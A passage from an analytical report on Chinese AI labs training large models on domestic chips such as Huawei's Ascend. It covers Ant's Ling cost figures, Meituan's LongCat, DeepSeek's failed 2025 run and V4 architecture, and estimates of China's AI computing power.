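2. It put the same text back into later batches at random.
3. If the spike continued, it lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

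Ant attributes spikes mostly to particular combinations of text and the running averages that guide training, so the remedy would be useful on Nvidia chips too.

### What Ling's cost comparison measures

Ant estimates that pre-training on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan (about $880,000) on its premium chip, device D, and 5.08 million yuan (about $700,000) on a lower-grade system, a saving of 20 per cent. The report gives the speed, memory and hourly price of each device. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures, assuming that cost is chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price.

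| Device | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Yuan per hour | Yuan per hour for 1,000 TFLOPS | Utilisation that gives Ant's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7.00 | 18.9 | 18% |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.50 | 37.5 | 35% |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10.00 | 32.1 | 30% |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.50 | 27.8 | 21% |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | 38.4 | 36% |

Chip C matches the published speed and memory of Nvidia's A100 or A800, chip D matches those of the H100 or H800, and chip E almost exactly matches those of the H20. Chip A has as much memory as Huawei's 910B but is somewhat faster than the estimate for that chip. Ant lists chip D among the chips it used, although the paper's subtitle ends "without Premium GPUs". Ling is therefore evidence of training on mixed hardware, and the Chinese share of that hardware is unknown.

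Only device A is cheaper than D for the same peak speed. Training on B, C or E would have saved money only if utilisation was higher than on D. The utilisation figures are all plausible, so the cost is not enough to identify the chips in the lower-grade system.

The result also depends on a rather weak baseline. At Ant's price, the premium chip, D, must have run at about 21 per cent of its peak, while DeepSeek reached 35 per cent on the H800. At 35 per cent, D would have cost about 3.9 million yuan per trillion tokens, less than the lower-grade system. DeepSeek used FP8 and a different model, so Ant might not have been able to match it, but good engineering can make a larger difference than the choice of chip.

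Prices matter just as much. Ant valued D at 27.5 yuan an hour, or about $3.80, nearly twice the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for an H800. At $2, the premium run would have been much cheaper than the alternative. Ant's higher price may reflect what such chips cost a Chinese company in 2025. If so, the saving is real for Ant but is little evidence of technical efficiency.

Ant did not train full copies of Ling-Plus on both premium and lower-grade chips, so the comparison doesn't test whether the hardware affected the model's quality. It also covers only computing, not the engineers who made five platforms work together. Ling still shows that a company short of H800s could use weaker chips to finish a competitive model at an affordable cost.

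### China Telecom, iFlytek and Zhipu

The state-owned operator China Telecom has the longest published series of models trained on Ascend. It used 640 Nvidia A100s for an early version of its TeleChat model, then moved to a cluster of up to about 8,000 Ascend processors, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a family of MoE models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters, trained entirely on Ascend.

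The next generation appeared in November 2026. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a model with 285 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, which China Telecom pre-trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs and released as Xing4.1-Preview. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) explains that China Telecom wanted fewer than 20 billion active parameters because AI agents call a model many times in a row, and the delays add up.

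China Telecom's engineers, like Huawei's, adapted their model's shape to the Ascend chips and had to tune the servers' CPUs. They tested a shallower network with wider expert layers, and they reserved CPU cores in each server so that other tasks would not delay instructions to the Ascend chips.

iFlytek, a speech and AI company, had a strong reason to move early, because since 2019 the United States has required a licence to sell it American technology. In January 2024 it announced that it had trained its Spark V3.5 model on Feixing One, a cluster it had built with Huawei. This was a company announcement without the throughput figures or chip-by-chip detail that would allow a check like the one on Pangu.

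Zhipu, a Beijing lab, announced in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend chips. The South China Morning Post also covered GLM-Image among models trained on local chips (Shen 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*). But GLM-Image's nine-billion-parameter core started from an older Zhipu language model, so the announcement doesn't establish that all the pre-training behind it ran on Chinese chips.

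Zhipu's release notes for GLM-5, its much larger language model of February 2026, described inference, or running the model, on Ascend and several other Chinese processors. Some press accounts said that Huawei chips had also trained it, but that claim does not appear in the notes. Huawei's work with the lab MiniMax on the M4 model also involves inference. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, report that Huawei contributed a plug-in to vLLM, a program for running finished models.

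### Meituan's LongCat models

Meituan, a food delivery company, released the largest of these models, LongCat-2.0, in June 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with 560 billion in the earlier LongCat-Flash (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025). LongCat-2.0 activates between 33 and 56 billion parameters per token, with an average of 48 billion. Some of its experts do no computation, so the model uses less computation on easy tokens that it sends to them.

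Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card states that the company trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", using more than 35 trillion tokens. An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work. Meituan did not name the supplier, but it said it had used HCCL, Huawei's communication software (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*). This strongly suggests that the chips were Huawei's Ascend processors.

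LongCat-2.0's pre-training took about:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is three times as much as V3's. Meituan says it used a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips and processed more than a trillion tokens a day once the run was stable (杨, 2026, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*). If all 50,000 were working on pre-training, each achieved about 67 trillion FLOP per second, a little more than the 57 trillion Huawei got from each chip a year earlier. If the chips were 910Cs, that is only about 9 per cent of their estimated peak, and Meituan made up for low utilisation by using a very large number of chips.

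The figures are at least consistent with one another. At a trillion tokens a day, training on 35 trillion tokens takes 35 days, or 1.75 million chip-days on 50,000 chips. The model card gives "millions of accelerator-days", which would fit a run that was somewhat slower at the start.

Hardware faults are a serious problem at this scale. Meituan says automatic recovery, and software that could add or remove chips during a run, cut the daily fault rate by more than 70 per cent. It also wrote operations that give bit-for-bit identical results every time, so engineers could spot a chip that was calculating wrongly. According to the model card, the company never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

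Meituan called LongCat-2.0 China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware. China Telecom's report on TeleChat3-MoE had described training at that size on Ascend chips six months earlier, so the claim to be first is doubtful.

In November 2026 Meituan released LongCat-2.5, which is the same size as LongCat-2.0 and also handles images. 快科技's *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5* (2026) reports that it builds on LongCat-2.0 and that Meituan improved its long-context training on Chinese hardware.

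The table lists these cases. It leaves out DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which used Chinese chips only for inference at its release. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from an outside team, later post-trained the model on Ascend.

| Model | Date | Total / active parameters | Chips | Work done on Chinese chips | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark V3.5 (iFlytek) | January 2024 | not disclosed | Ascend | Training, stages not separated | Company announcement |
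| Ling-Plus (Ant) | March 2025 | 290 billion / 28.8 billion | Five unnamed kinds, some apparently Nvidia's | An unknown share of pre-training | Technical report |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | May 2025 | 718 billion / 39 billion | About 6,000 Ascends | Pre-training and post-training | Technical report |
| TeleChat2 series (China Telecom) | July 2025 | up to 115 billion, all active | Up to about 8,000 Ascends | Pre-training | Technical report |
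| TeleChat3-MoE (China Telecom) | December 2025 | 105 billion to over 1 trillion total | Ascend | Pre-training and post-training | Technical report |
| GLM-Image (Zhipu) | January 2026 | about 16 billion total | Ascend | Training from an existing language model | Company announcement, press |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | 744 billion / 40 billion | Ascend and others | Inference | Company release notes |
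| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion / 48 billion | 50,000, probably Ascend | Pre-training, post-training and inference | Company model card, press |
| Intern Lumina U2 | October 2026 | MoE with 256 experts per layer | Ascend | Training and inference | Technical report |
| LongCat-2.5 (Meituan) | November 2026 | 1.6 trillion / 48 billion | Chinese, not named | Long-context training and inference, building on LongCat-2.0 | Press report of company announcement |
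| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom) | November 2026 | 285 billion / 17 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pre-training and post-training | Technical report, press |

### The strongest model of 2026

LongCat-2.5 is probably the strongest model of 2026 with documented pre-training on Chinese chips, if one accepts Meituan's account of LongCat-2.0 as documentation for both models. At release, Meituan compared LongCat-2.5 with four American models on nine benchmarks. It came first on several, including BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web and on which it scored 91.9. On AutomationBench it scored 51.8, against 50.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It was somewhat behind the best American models on coding and command-line tasks.

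LongCat-2.5's first place in Meituan's comparison does not show that it matched the frontier of November 2026. Meituan reported the results itself, and the American models in the comparison were no longer the newest. In late October, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had already ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46.

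LongCat-2.0 had been further behind at its own release. Meituan reported a score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on real software problems. That was slightly above GPT-5.5's 58.6 but well below Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2. LongCat-2.0 also scored 70.8 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 78 in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Meituan and Artificial Analysis may have used different set-ups, but the gap suggests that LongCat-2.0 was not the best Chinese model for command-line work.

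The evidence for Xing4.1-Preview is better because its technical report names the chip and gives the number used, and its ranking comes from outside the company. In the November 2026 tables of SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation, it came third for coding with 73.3 points, a substantial ten points ahead of the version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in fourth place. It also tied for third on agent tasks with 96.2 points, 0.4 behind the leader, as 量子位 reports. The agent scores are so close together that this ranking means little.

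## DeepSeek's move toward Ascend: the failed 2025 run, V4 and the plan for V5

Unlike some other labs, DeepSeek has not documented pre-training a model on Chinese chips. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend processors that year and failed. Its next large model, V4, runs on Ascend, but DeepSeek has said much less about the chips used to train it than it did for V3.

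### The failed run

The Financial Times reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia to Ascend after it released R1 in January 2025. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* says that DeepSeek then had persistent technical problems training R2, the planned successor to R1, and that the team never completed a successful run, even though Huawei sent engineers to help on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, where Huawei's engineers had more success, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

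Industry sources told the Financial Times that Chinese chips lagged behind Nvidia's in stability, software and the connections between chips. All three matter more in training than in inference, which is running a finished model. Thousands of chips must finish each training step together, so one fault can stop them all, while a chip failure during inference affects only the users served by that group of chips.

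Software is the most plausible of the three causes. DeepSeek's training program for V3 depended on FP8 arithmetic, which the Ascend 910 series lacks, and on communication code written in Nvidia's own instruction language. The role of slow connections is harder to judge. A 910C's links are rated at about twice the speed of the H800's NVLink, so if connections were a problem, either the links fell short of that rating or DeepSeek was using older 910B servers.

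Huawei had already trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has nearly the same shape as V3, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, so DeepSeek's failure doesn't show that the chips couldn't train such a model. But Huawei had designed that model for its chips and could fix its own software, while DeepSeek had to adapt methods it had built for Nvidia hardware. The Decoder doesn't report how many chips DeepSeek used or which stage of training failed. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, so the failed run may also have been post-training.

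R2's delay had other reported causes. In June 2025, TechNode (2025) cited a report by The Information that a shortage of H20s was delaying the model and that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with its performance. The length of the delay is therefore a poor measure of how much trouble DeepSeek had with Ascend.

A week after the Financial Times report, DeepSeek released V3.1 and said the model's number format suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", according to Fortune (2025). The format, UE8M0, uses all eight of its bits for an exponent, so it can represent only powers of two. It suits the scaling factors that DeepSeek attaches to small blocks of FP8 numbers, because multiplying by a power of two causes no rounding. It could not store a model's weights, because many of them are negative and the format cannot represent negative numbers.

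Huawei's Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell generation both support this kind of block scaling, so the format is not evidence that a Chinese chip trained V3.1. It did make DeepSeek's models easier to run on future Chinese chips.

### V4's shorter memory

DeepSeek released preview versions of two V4 models on 24 April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Both can handle texts of a million tokens. In its paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. The compute figures in the table come from the rule of thumb used throughout.

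| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 671 billion / 37 billion | 284 billion / 13 billion | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 43 | 61 |
| Routed experts per layer (used per token) | 256 (8) | 256 (6) | 384 (6) |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The largest change is in attention. V3 compressed what it stored about each earlier token but still compared every new token with all of them. V4 also merges neighbouring tokens, in two ways that mostly alternate from layer to layer:

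- Compressed sparse attention combines the stored keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A small "indexer" scores all the entries cheaply, and the main attention step reads only the highest-scoring 1,024 of them in V4-Pro.
- Heavily compressed attention combines every 128 tokens into one entry and reads every entry.

Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most. For the millionth token of a text, one layer of V4-Pro has this much to work through:

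| Type of attention | Compressed or ordinary entries | Entries the main attention step reads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compressed sparse | 250,000 | 1,152 |
| Heavily compressed | about 7,800 | about 7,900 |

The memory saving follows from the size of an entry. Each holds 512 numbers, 64 of them in 16 bits and the rest in 8, which makes 576 bytes. The indexer needs another 64 bytes per entry in the sparse layers. About 30 of V4-Pro's 61 layers are sparse:

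250,000 entries × 640 bytes × 30 layers ≈ 4.8 gigabytes

The heavily compressed layers add only about 0.14 gigabytes. V3's method would need about 70 gigabytes for the same text, nearly the whole memory of an H800. DeepSeek itself compares V4-Pro with V3.2, a later version of V3. At a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 10 per cent as much storage for keys and values and 27 per cent as much arithmetic per generated token.

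The new attention also reduced the compute needed to train on long texts. In V3, comparing tokens with each other added about 28 billion FLOP per token at a sequence length of about 4,000. At 64,000 tokens, it would add 16 times as much, about 450 billion, which is more than the 294 billion FLOP per token that all of V4-Pro's active parameters require. DeepSeek began training V4-Flash with dense attention, which reads every entry, and switched to the sparse version when it lengthened the sequences to 64,000 tokens. Flash then used sparse attention for most of its training.

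### Experts without a server limit

V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but activates only 1.3 times as many per token. Each token uses six of a layer's 384 routed experts, or 1.6 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent in V3. In V4-Pro's first three layers, a fixed rule assigns experts based only on which token it is.

For V4, DeepSeek removed V3's rule that a token could go to at most four servers. V4 sends each token to six experts, which can be on at most six servers, so the worst case involves less traffic between servers than it would have for V3, which uses eight experts. DeepSeek writes that it also redesigned how it divides work among chips to keep training efficient.

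Its new method for moving tokens between experts works in waves, each covering a few experts:

1. The chips send the first wave's tokens to their experts.
2. When those tokens have arrived, the experts start calculating while the tokens for the second wave travel.
3. The first wave's results return while the second wave calculates and the third wave's tokens travel.

This hides the communication completely if the links are fast enough for the chip's arithmetic. DeepSeek derives the necessary ratio. Let *h* be the number of values that represent a token and *d* the width of an expert, which is 3,072 in V4-Pro. An expert consists of three grids of *h* × *d* parameters, so it performs 6*hd* operations on a token. The token travels out in FP8 and back in BF16, which takes 3*h* bytes:

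6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 operations per byte

A link that carries one gigabyte per second in each direction can thus transfer data during computation without slowing a chip that performs about 6.1 trillion operations per second. The table applies this ratio to the chips in earlier sections. The 910C lacks FP8, so its row is based on the assumption that tokens travel in 16 bits both ways.

| Link | Bandwidth each way (GB/s) | Arithmetic speed it can keep up with (TFLOPS) | Chip's peak (TFLOPS) |
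|---|---|---|---|
| H800, between servers | 50 | 307 | 1,979 in FP8 |
| H800, inside a server | 200 | 1,229 | 1,979 in FP8 |
| Ascend 910C in a CloudMatrix 384 | 400 | 1,843 | about 780 in BF16 |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 6,144 | 1,000 in FP8 |

By this measure, Huawei's linked systems have bandwidth to spare for V4's experts, while H800s in different servers do not. In practice, H800s need less bandwidth than this measure implies, because they run far below their peak speed and a token with two experts on the same server needs to cross the network only once. Still, slow connections should be a much smaller obstacle to training V4 on a CloudMatrix system than the 2025 reports about Ascend suggest.

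DeepSeek tested the wave method on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The method made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong version without it. Some work that needs quick responses, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning, ran up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek published the Nvidia version of the code.

### FP4 weights

V4's expert weights use the 4-bit format FP4. DeepSeek introduced it in post-training so that the model could adapt to the coarser rounding before release. In each training step, the program does the following:

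1. It takes the master copy of the weights, stored in 32 bits, and rounds the experts' weights to FP4.
2. It converts the rounded weights to FP8, which can represent them exactly.
3. It runs the calculations with its existing FP8 code and applies the adjustments to the 32-bit master copy.

Training computations therefore stayed in FP8. FP4 helps when the model generates text, because the chip reads about half as many bytes for each expert. V4-Pro's routed experts contain about 1.55 trillion parameters. In FP4, with a one-byte scaling factor for every 32 weights, they take up about 820 gigabytes, compared with 1,550 in FP8, so they could fit on seven Ascend 950PRs instead of thirteen.

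Blackwell and the Ascend 950 have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, but the H800 does not. That doesn't show which chips DeepSeek trained on, since anyone who runs V4 on newer hardware can benefit from the 4-bit format.

### Nearly three times V3's compute

V4-Pro's pre-training took about:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The paper's summary gives "more than 32T" tokens for both models, and 32 trillion would make the total 9.4 × 10²⁴. Either way, the total is nearly three times V3's. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have needed about 160 days at the speed they reached in training V3, so the company probably used more chips or faster ones.

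V4-Flash is the better evidence of efficiency. Its pre-training took about a quarter less compute than V3's, yet before post-training it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests. It scored 68.3 to V3.2's 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but 56.8 to 63.9 on the programming test BigCodeBench. Part of the gain came from better data, not the model's design. DeepSeek also used far more compute to train a stronger model.

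### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek reported the type and number of chips it used for V3, along with the GPU-hours, but it gives none of these in the infrastructure and pre-training chapters of *DeepSeek-V4*. Several details suggest that it trained V4 on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek built the training program on V3's, including a modified DualPipe schedule. It describes the backward pass in terms of streaming multiprocessors, which are parts of an Nvidia GPU. It also refers to "our GPU cluster" when discussing post-training, whereas elsewhere in the paper it calls Huawei's chips NPUs. This evidence is only suggestive, because engineers sometimes use "GPU" loosely for any AI chip.

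Hours after the release, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. As reported there, Huawei didn't specify which stage. It could have meant a share of the pre-training, or generating answers for reinforcement learning, which is much easier to move to another chip. Flash accounts for only about a fifth of the two models' combined pre-training compute, so even if all of Flash's pre-training ran on Ascend chips, the remaining four-fifths could have run on another cluster.

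| Source | Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in its paper | It tested the wave method on Nvidia and Ascend chips | Inference speed |
| Huawei | Its chips did part of the training | V4-Flash, stage not given |
| A US official | DeepSeek used Blackwell chips | V4's training, without published evidence |
| Press reports and analysts | V4 "runs on" Huawei chips, or ends China's dependence on foreign ones | Mostly inference |

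Some press accounts went well beyond what the two companies had said. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* quotes industry analysts as saying that V4 marked the end of Chinese AI's reliance on overseas chips. The article also mentions a complete reference program for training V4 on one of Huawei's linked systems, but Huawei offered that program to companies that wanted to fine-tune the finished model, so it isn't evidence of how V4 was originally trained. Emirates 24|7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* notes that DeepSeek had acknowledged using Nvidia chips but had not said whether they were subject to export bans.

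The evidence about inference is much firmer. DeepSeek let Chinese chip makers, but not Nvidia or AMD, test V4 before release, which was unusual for a major model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT could run V4 on the day it came out. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek told customers capacity would be limited until Huawei shipped 950PR systems in large numbers in the second half of the year. DeepSeek was evidently counting on Ascend chips to serve its users.

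The simplest account that fits these statements is that DeepSeek did most of V4's pre-training on Nvidia chips and used Ascend chips for some work on the smaller model. Ascend hardware could probably have handled a run of this size, given enough chips. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, which appeared two months later, on 50,000 Chinese chips. That model has almost the same total and active parameter counts as V4-Pro and took about the same compute to train.

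### Post-training V4 on 910Cs

After V4's release, a team outside DeepSeek that included Huawei trained the model further on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, which cites the Shenzhen government. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published the technical report. The team adjusted all 1.6 trillion of V4-Pro's parameters, while many less demanding fine-tuning methods change only a small fraction.

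The work aimed to make V4 better at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. The model first learned to predict the next token in texts about the subject (continued pre-training), then learned from 10,000 worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). The team checked its synthetic training texts with software that solves such problems.

The team tested the stages separately on V4-Flash. On a benchmark that involves turning a description into a correct mathematical model, Flash scored 34.3 per cent at first, 48.7 per cent after fine-tuning alone and 59.4 per cent with continued pre-training as well. V4-Pro's average over four benchmarks rose from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent. These gains come from the training data, which would probably have produced them on Nvidia chips too. The training's success and speed are more useful evidence about the hardware.

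With a publicly available training recipe, V4-Pro reached only 11.7 per cent model FLOP utilisation. *SLAI T-Rex* gives a detailed account of where the time went:

| Activity | Share of the chips' working time |
|---|---|
| Combining results and adjustments across chips | 25.2% |
| Passing data between groups of layers | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 7.6% |
| Other communication | 0.2% |
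| Calculation | 47.8% |

Sending tokens to their experts took little time, which agrees with the estimate above that Huawei's links are fast enough. V4's sparse attention was a greater problem, taking about a quarter of the calculation time, more than all the large matrix multiplications together. An Ascend chip is good at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, but sparse attention has to fetch selected entries from scattered places in memory, which leaves the chip's arithmetic units mostly idle. A method that reduces arithmetic can therefore save much less time on a chip that is slow at irregular work.

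The team changed how it divided the model among chips, stopped the servers' CPUs from delaying the Ascend chips, and rewrote the slowest kernels, partly with an AI agent. Utilisation rose to 34.2 per cent, nearly three times the starting figure. If that is a percentage of the 910C's estimated peak, each chip performed about 267 trillion useful operations per second. The H800s used to train V3 averaged 343 trillion, though the two figures may count different operations.

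This is good evidence that Ascend software had improved since the failed run, but pre-training is a harder test. At the same speed, 1,000 of these chips would need about 14 months to pre-train V4-Pro, so a lab would have to use many thousands, and the number of faults rises with the number of chips. Pre-training also involves 33 trillion tokens, while the fine-tuning examples would total 100 million even at 10,000 tokens each. Small numerical errors therefore have far less time to accumulate during fine-tuning.

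Post-training also starts from a model that already works. DeepSeek repeatedly ran into loss spikes while pre-training V4 and traced them to extreme values in the expert layers. Going back to an earlier saved copy of the model helped only for a while. DeepSeek's main remedy was to choose each token's experts using slightly older parameters, so that sudden changes in the model did not immediately affect the choice. This slowed training by about 20 per cent, so the program switched it on only after a spike. Engineers working on unfamiliar chips would have to distinguish such spikes from faults in the hardware or its software.

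The Shenzhen team did not report using reinforcement learning on V4, although DeepSeek relies on it for reasoning. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, described the project as a major step but added that Chinese chip makers were still struggling with training.

### Orders, joint chip design and the plan for V5

Reports about DeepSeek's next step rely mostly on unnamed sources. In September 2026, two people told The Information that Liang had told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. That matches Huawei's schedule for the 950DT, the version with memory fast enough for training.

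Other buyers want the same chips. Liu reported in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of units of Huawei's next processor before V4's release. DeepSeek is much smaller, and its priority as a customer may depend on how useful it is to Huawei.

On 30 September DeepSeek published Ascend versions of much of its core software, which *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) examines in detail. The release included programs for multiplying matrices, moving tokens between experts and calculating attention, which a lab has to rewrite when it leaves Nvidia. DeepSeek also added Ascend support to TileLang, the programming language in which it wrote most of V4's kernels. An engineer using TileLang describes an operation on blocks of numbers, and a compiler turns the description into instructions for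 a particular chip. DeepSeek can therefore reuse part of its work on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, although the fastest kernels still need separate tuning.

Shan and Patel describe this as an exchange between Huawei, which needs a leading lab to prove its chips, and DeepSeek, which cannot buy all the computing power it wants. They expect DeepSeek to work mainly with Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that the newest release, on 1 December, was DeepInfer, the program DeepSeek uses to run its models on Ascend for paying users. Because DeepInfer is for inference, it provides little evidence of how ready the chips are for training.

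DeepSeek may also be influencing the chips themselves. In October, two people told The Information that the company was working closely with Huawei on the design of future AI processors, as The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* explains. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, describes the relationship as closer than is usual between a supplier and a customer. Neither account gives a feature that DeepSeek is known to have changed. But its V4 paper contains a public list of requests to chip makers in general:

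- enough link bandwidth to hide communication, and no more, since the extra silicon would bring little benefit
- enough spare power to run arithmetic, memory and network at full load together
- faster signals between chips, so that a chip can send data without waiting for another to ask for it

The first request would save Huawei some effort, because by DeepSeek's formula the Ascend 950's links are already about six times as fast as V4-Pro's expert traffic requires.

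On 3 November the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Ascend, citing several industry sources. The Chinese text, which Eastmoney republished, specifically mentions pre-training. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) notes that Ascend had until then mainly run DeepSeek models that were already trained. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main training chip.

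The plan is realistic in terms of numbers. Suppose V5 takes three times V4-Pro's compute, about the same increase as from V3 to V4-Pro. If each 950DT reached the same share of its FP8 peak as V3's H800s, or 17 per cent, it would perform about 173 trillion useful operations per second. A 90-day run would then need:

2.9 × 10²⁵ ÷ (173 trillion × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 22,000 chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, though that depends on uncertain supplies of memory. DeepSeek would need about 22,000 of them, or 7 per cent. But the reported causes of the 2025 failure were technical, so DeepSeek may find it easier to get the chips than to keep them working together for three months.

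## How much computing power the labs have compared with American ones

The 22,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek might need for V5 together have about the same peak speed as 11,000 H100s. By the best public estimate, that is less than half of 1 per cent of the AI computing power Chinese companies had in early 2026. But dozens of companies share that total, and American labs have far more.

### China's total and where it came from

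In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This total includes chips they had bought legally, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad. The shares in the table are calculated from ChinaTalk's median figures.

| Source of chips | Share | Best use | Main users | Exposure to Washington | Exposure to Beijing |
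|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before October 2022 | 2% | Experiments, post-training, smaller pre-training runs | Early buyers such as High-Flyer | Low | Low |
| Compliant chips | 14% | H800: pre-training; H20: inference and reinforcement learning | Mostly large internet companies, some startups | High for new purchases | High for new purchases |
| Rented abroad | 36% | Pre-training on public text | Companies with large budgets | High since November 2026 | Moderate, because of limits on exporting data |
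| Obtained without a licence | 16% | Any stage, but large clusters are hard to assemble and repair | Buyers willing to take the risk | High, through prosecutions | Low |
| Made in China | 32% | Inference and post-training; pre-training with more chips and engineering | Huawei's largest customers first | Moderate, through memory and chipmaking equipment | Low, since officials favour these chips |

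About two-thirds of the Chinese labs' computing power comes from American-designed chips. Their largest source of computing power is renting it abroad, which the US government restricted in November 2026.

The mix has probably changed since April. ChinaTalk left out H200s because Chinese buyers were still waiting for them. If Huawei makes as many chips in 2026 as Epoch AI forecasts, the Chinese-made part will roughly double.

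Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so Chinese companies had access to about 14 per cent of them. Much less was in China itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis of customs records which found that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. If 72 per cent of the 20 million went to the United States, the American share would be about 14 million.

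Chinese companies own an even smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese companies.

### Where the estimates are weakest

Legal imports are the easiest part to count, because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. ChinaTalk estimates them at 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents, a fairly narrow range. Chinese chip makers publish less, and their chips are harder to convert into H100-equivalents.

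ChinaTalk ran simulations to estimate the number of smuggled and rented chips, drawing at random 200,000 times from a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity. The spread of the results shows how much the assumptions matter, but it can't correct for a badly chosen range. A new court case can also change the estimate. ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after US prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges.

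Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025, compared with ChinaTalk's 452,000. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 per cent.

Rented capacity is even less certain. ChinaTalk estimates 600,000 to 1.8 million by adding an allowance for undiscovered clusters to known ones, such as INF Tech's. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million for what Chinese companies could be renting from cloud providers. The upper figure is a limit on what might be available, not a likely amount.

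A ChinaTalk colleague checked the total by estimating how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their work, and also got about 2.8 million. This is weaker support than it looks, because the result depends on how busy the chips are. A company whose chips run at 20 per cent of peak speed needs twice as many as one whose chips run at 40 per cent. The author also acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

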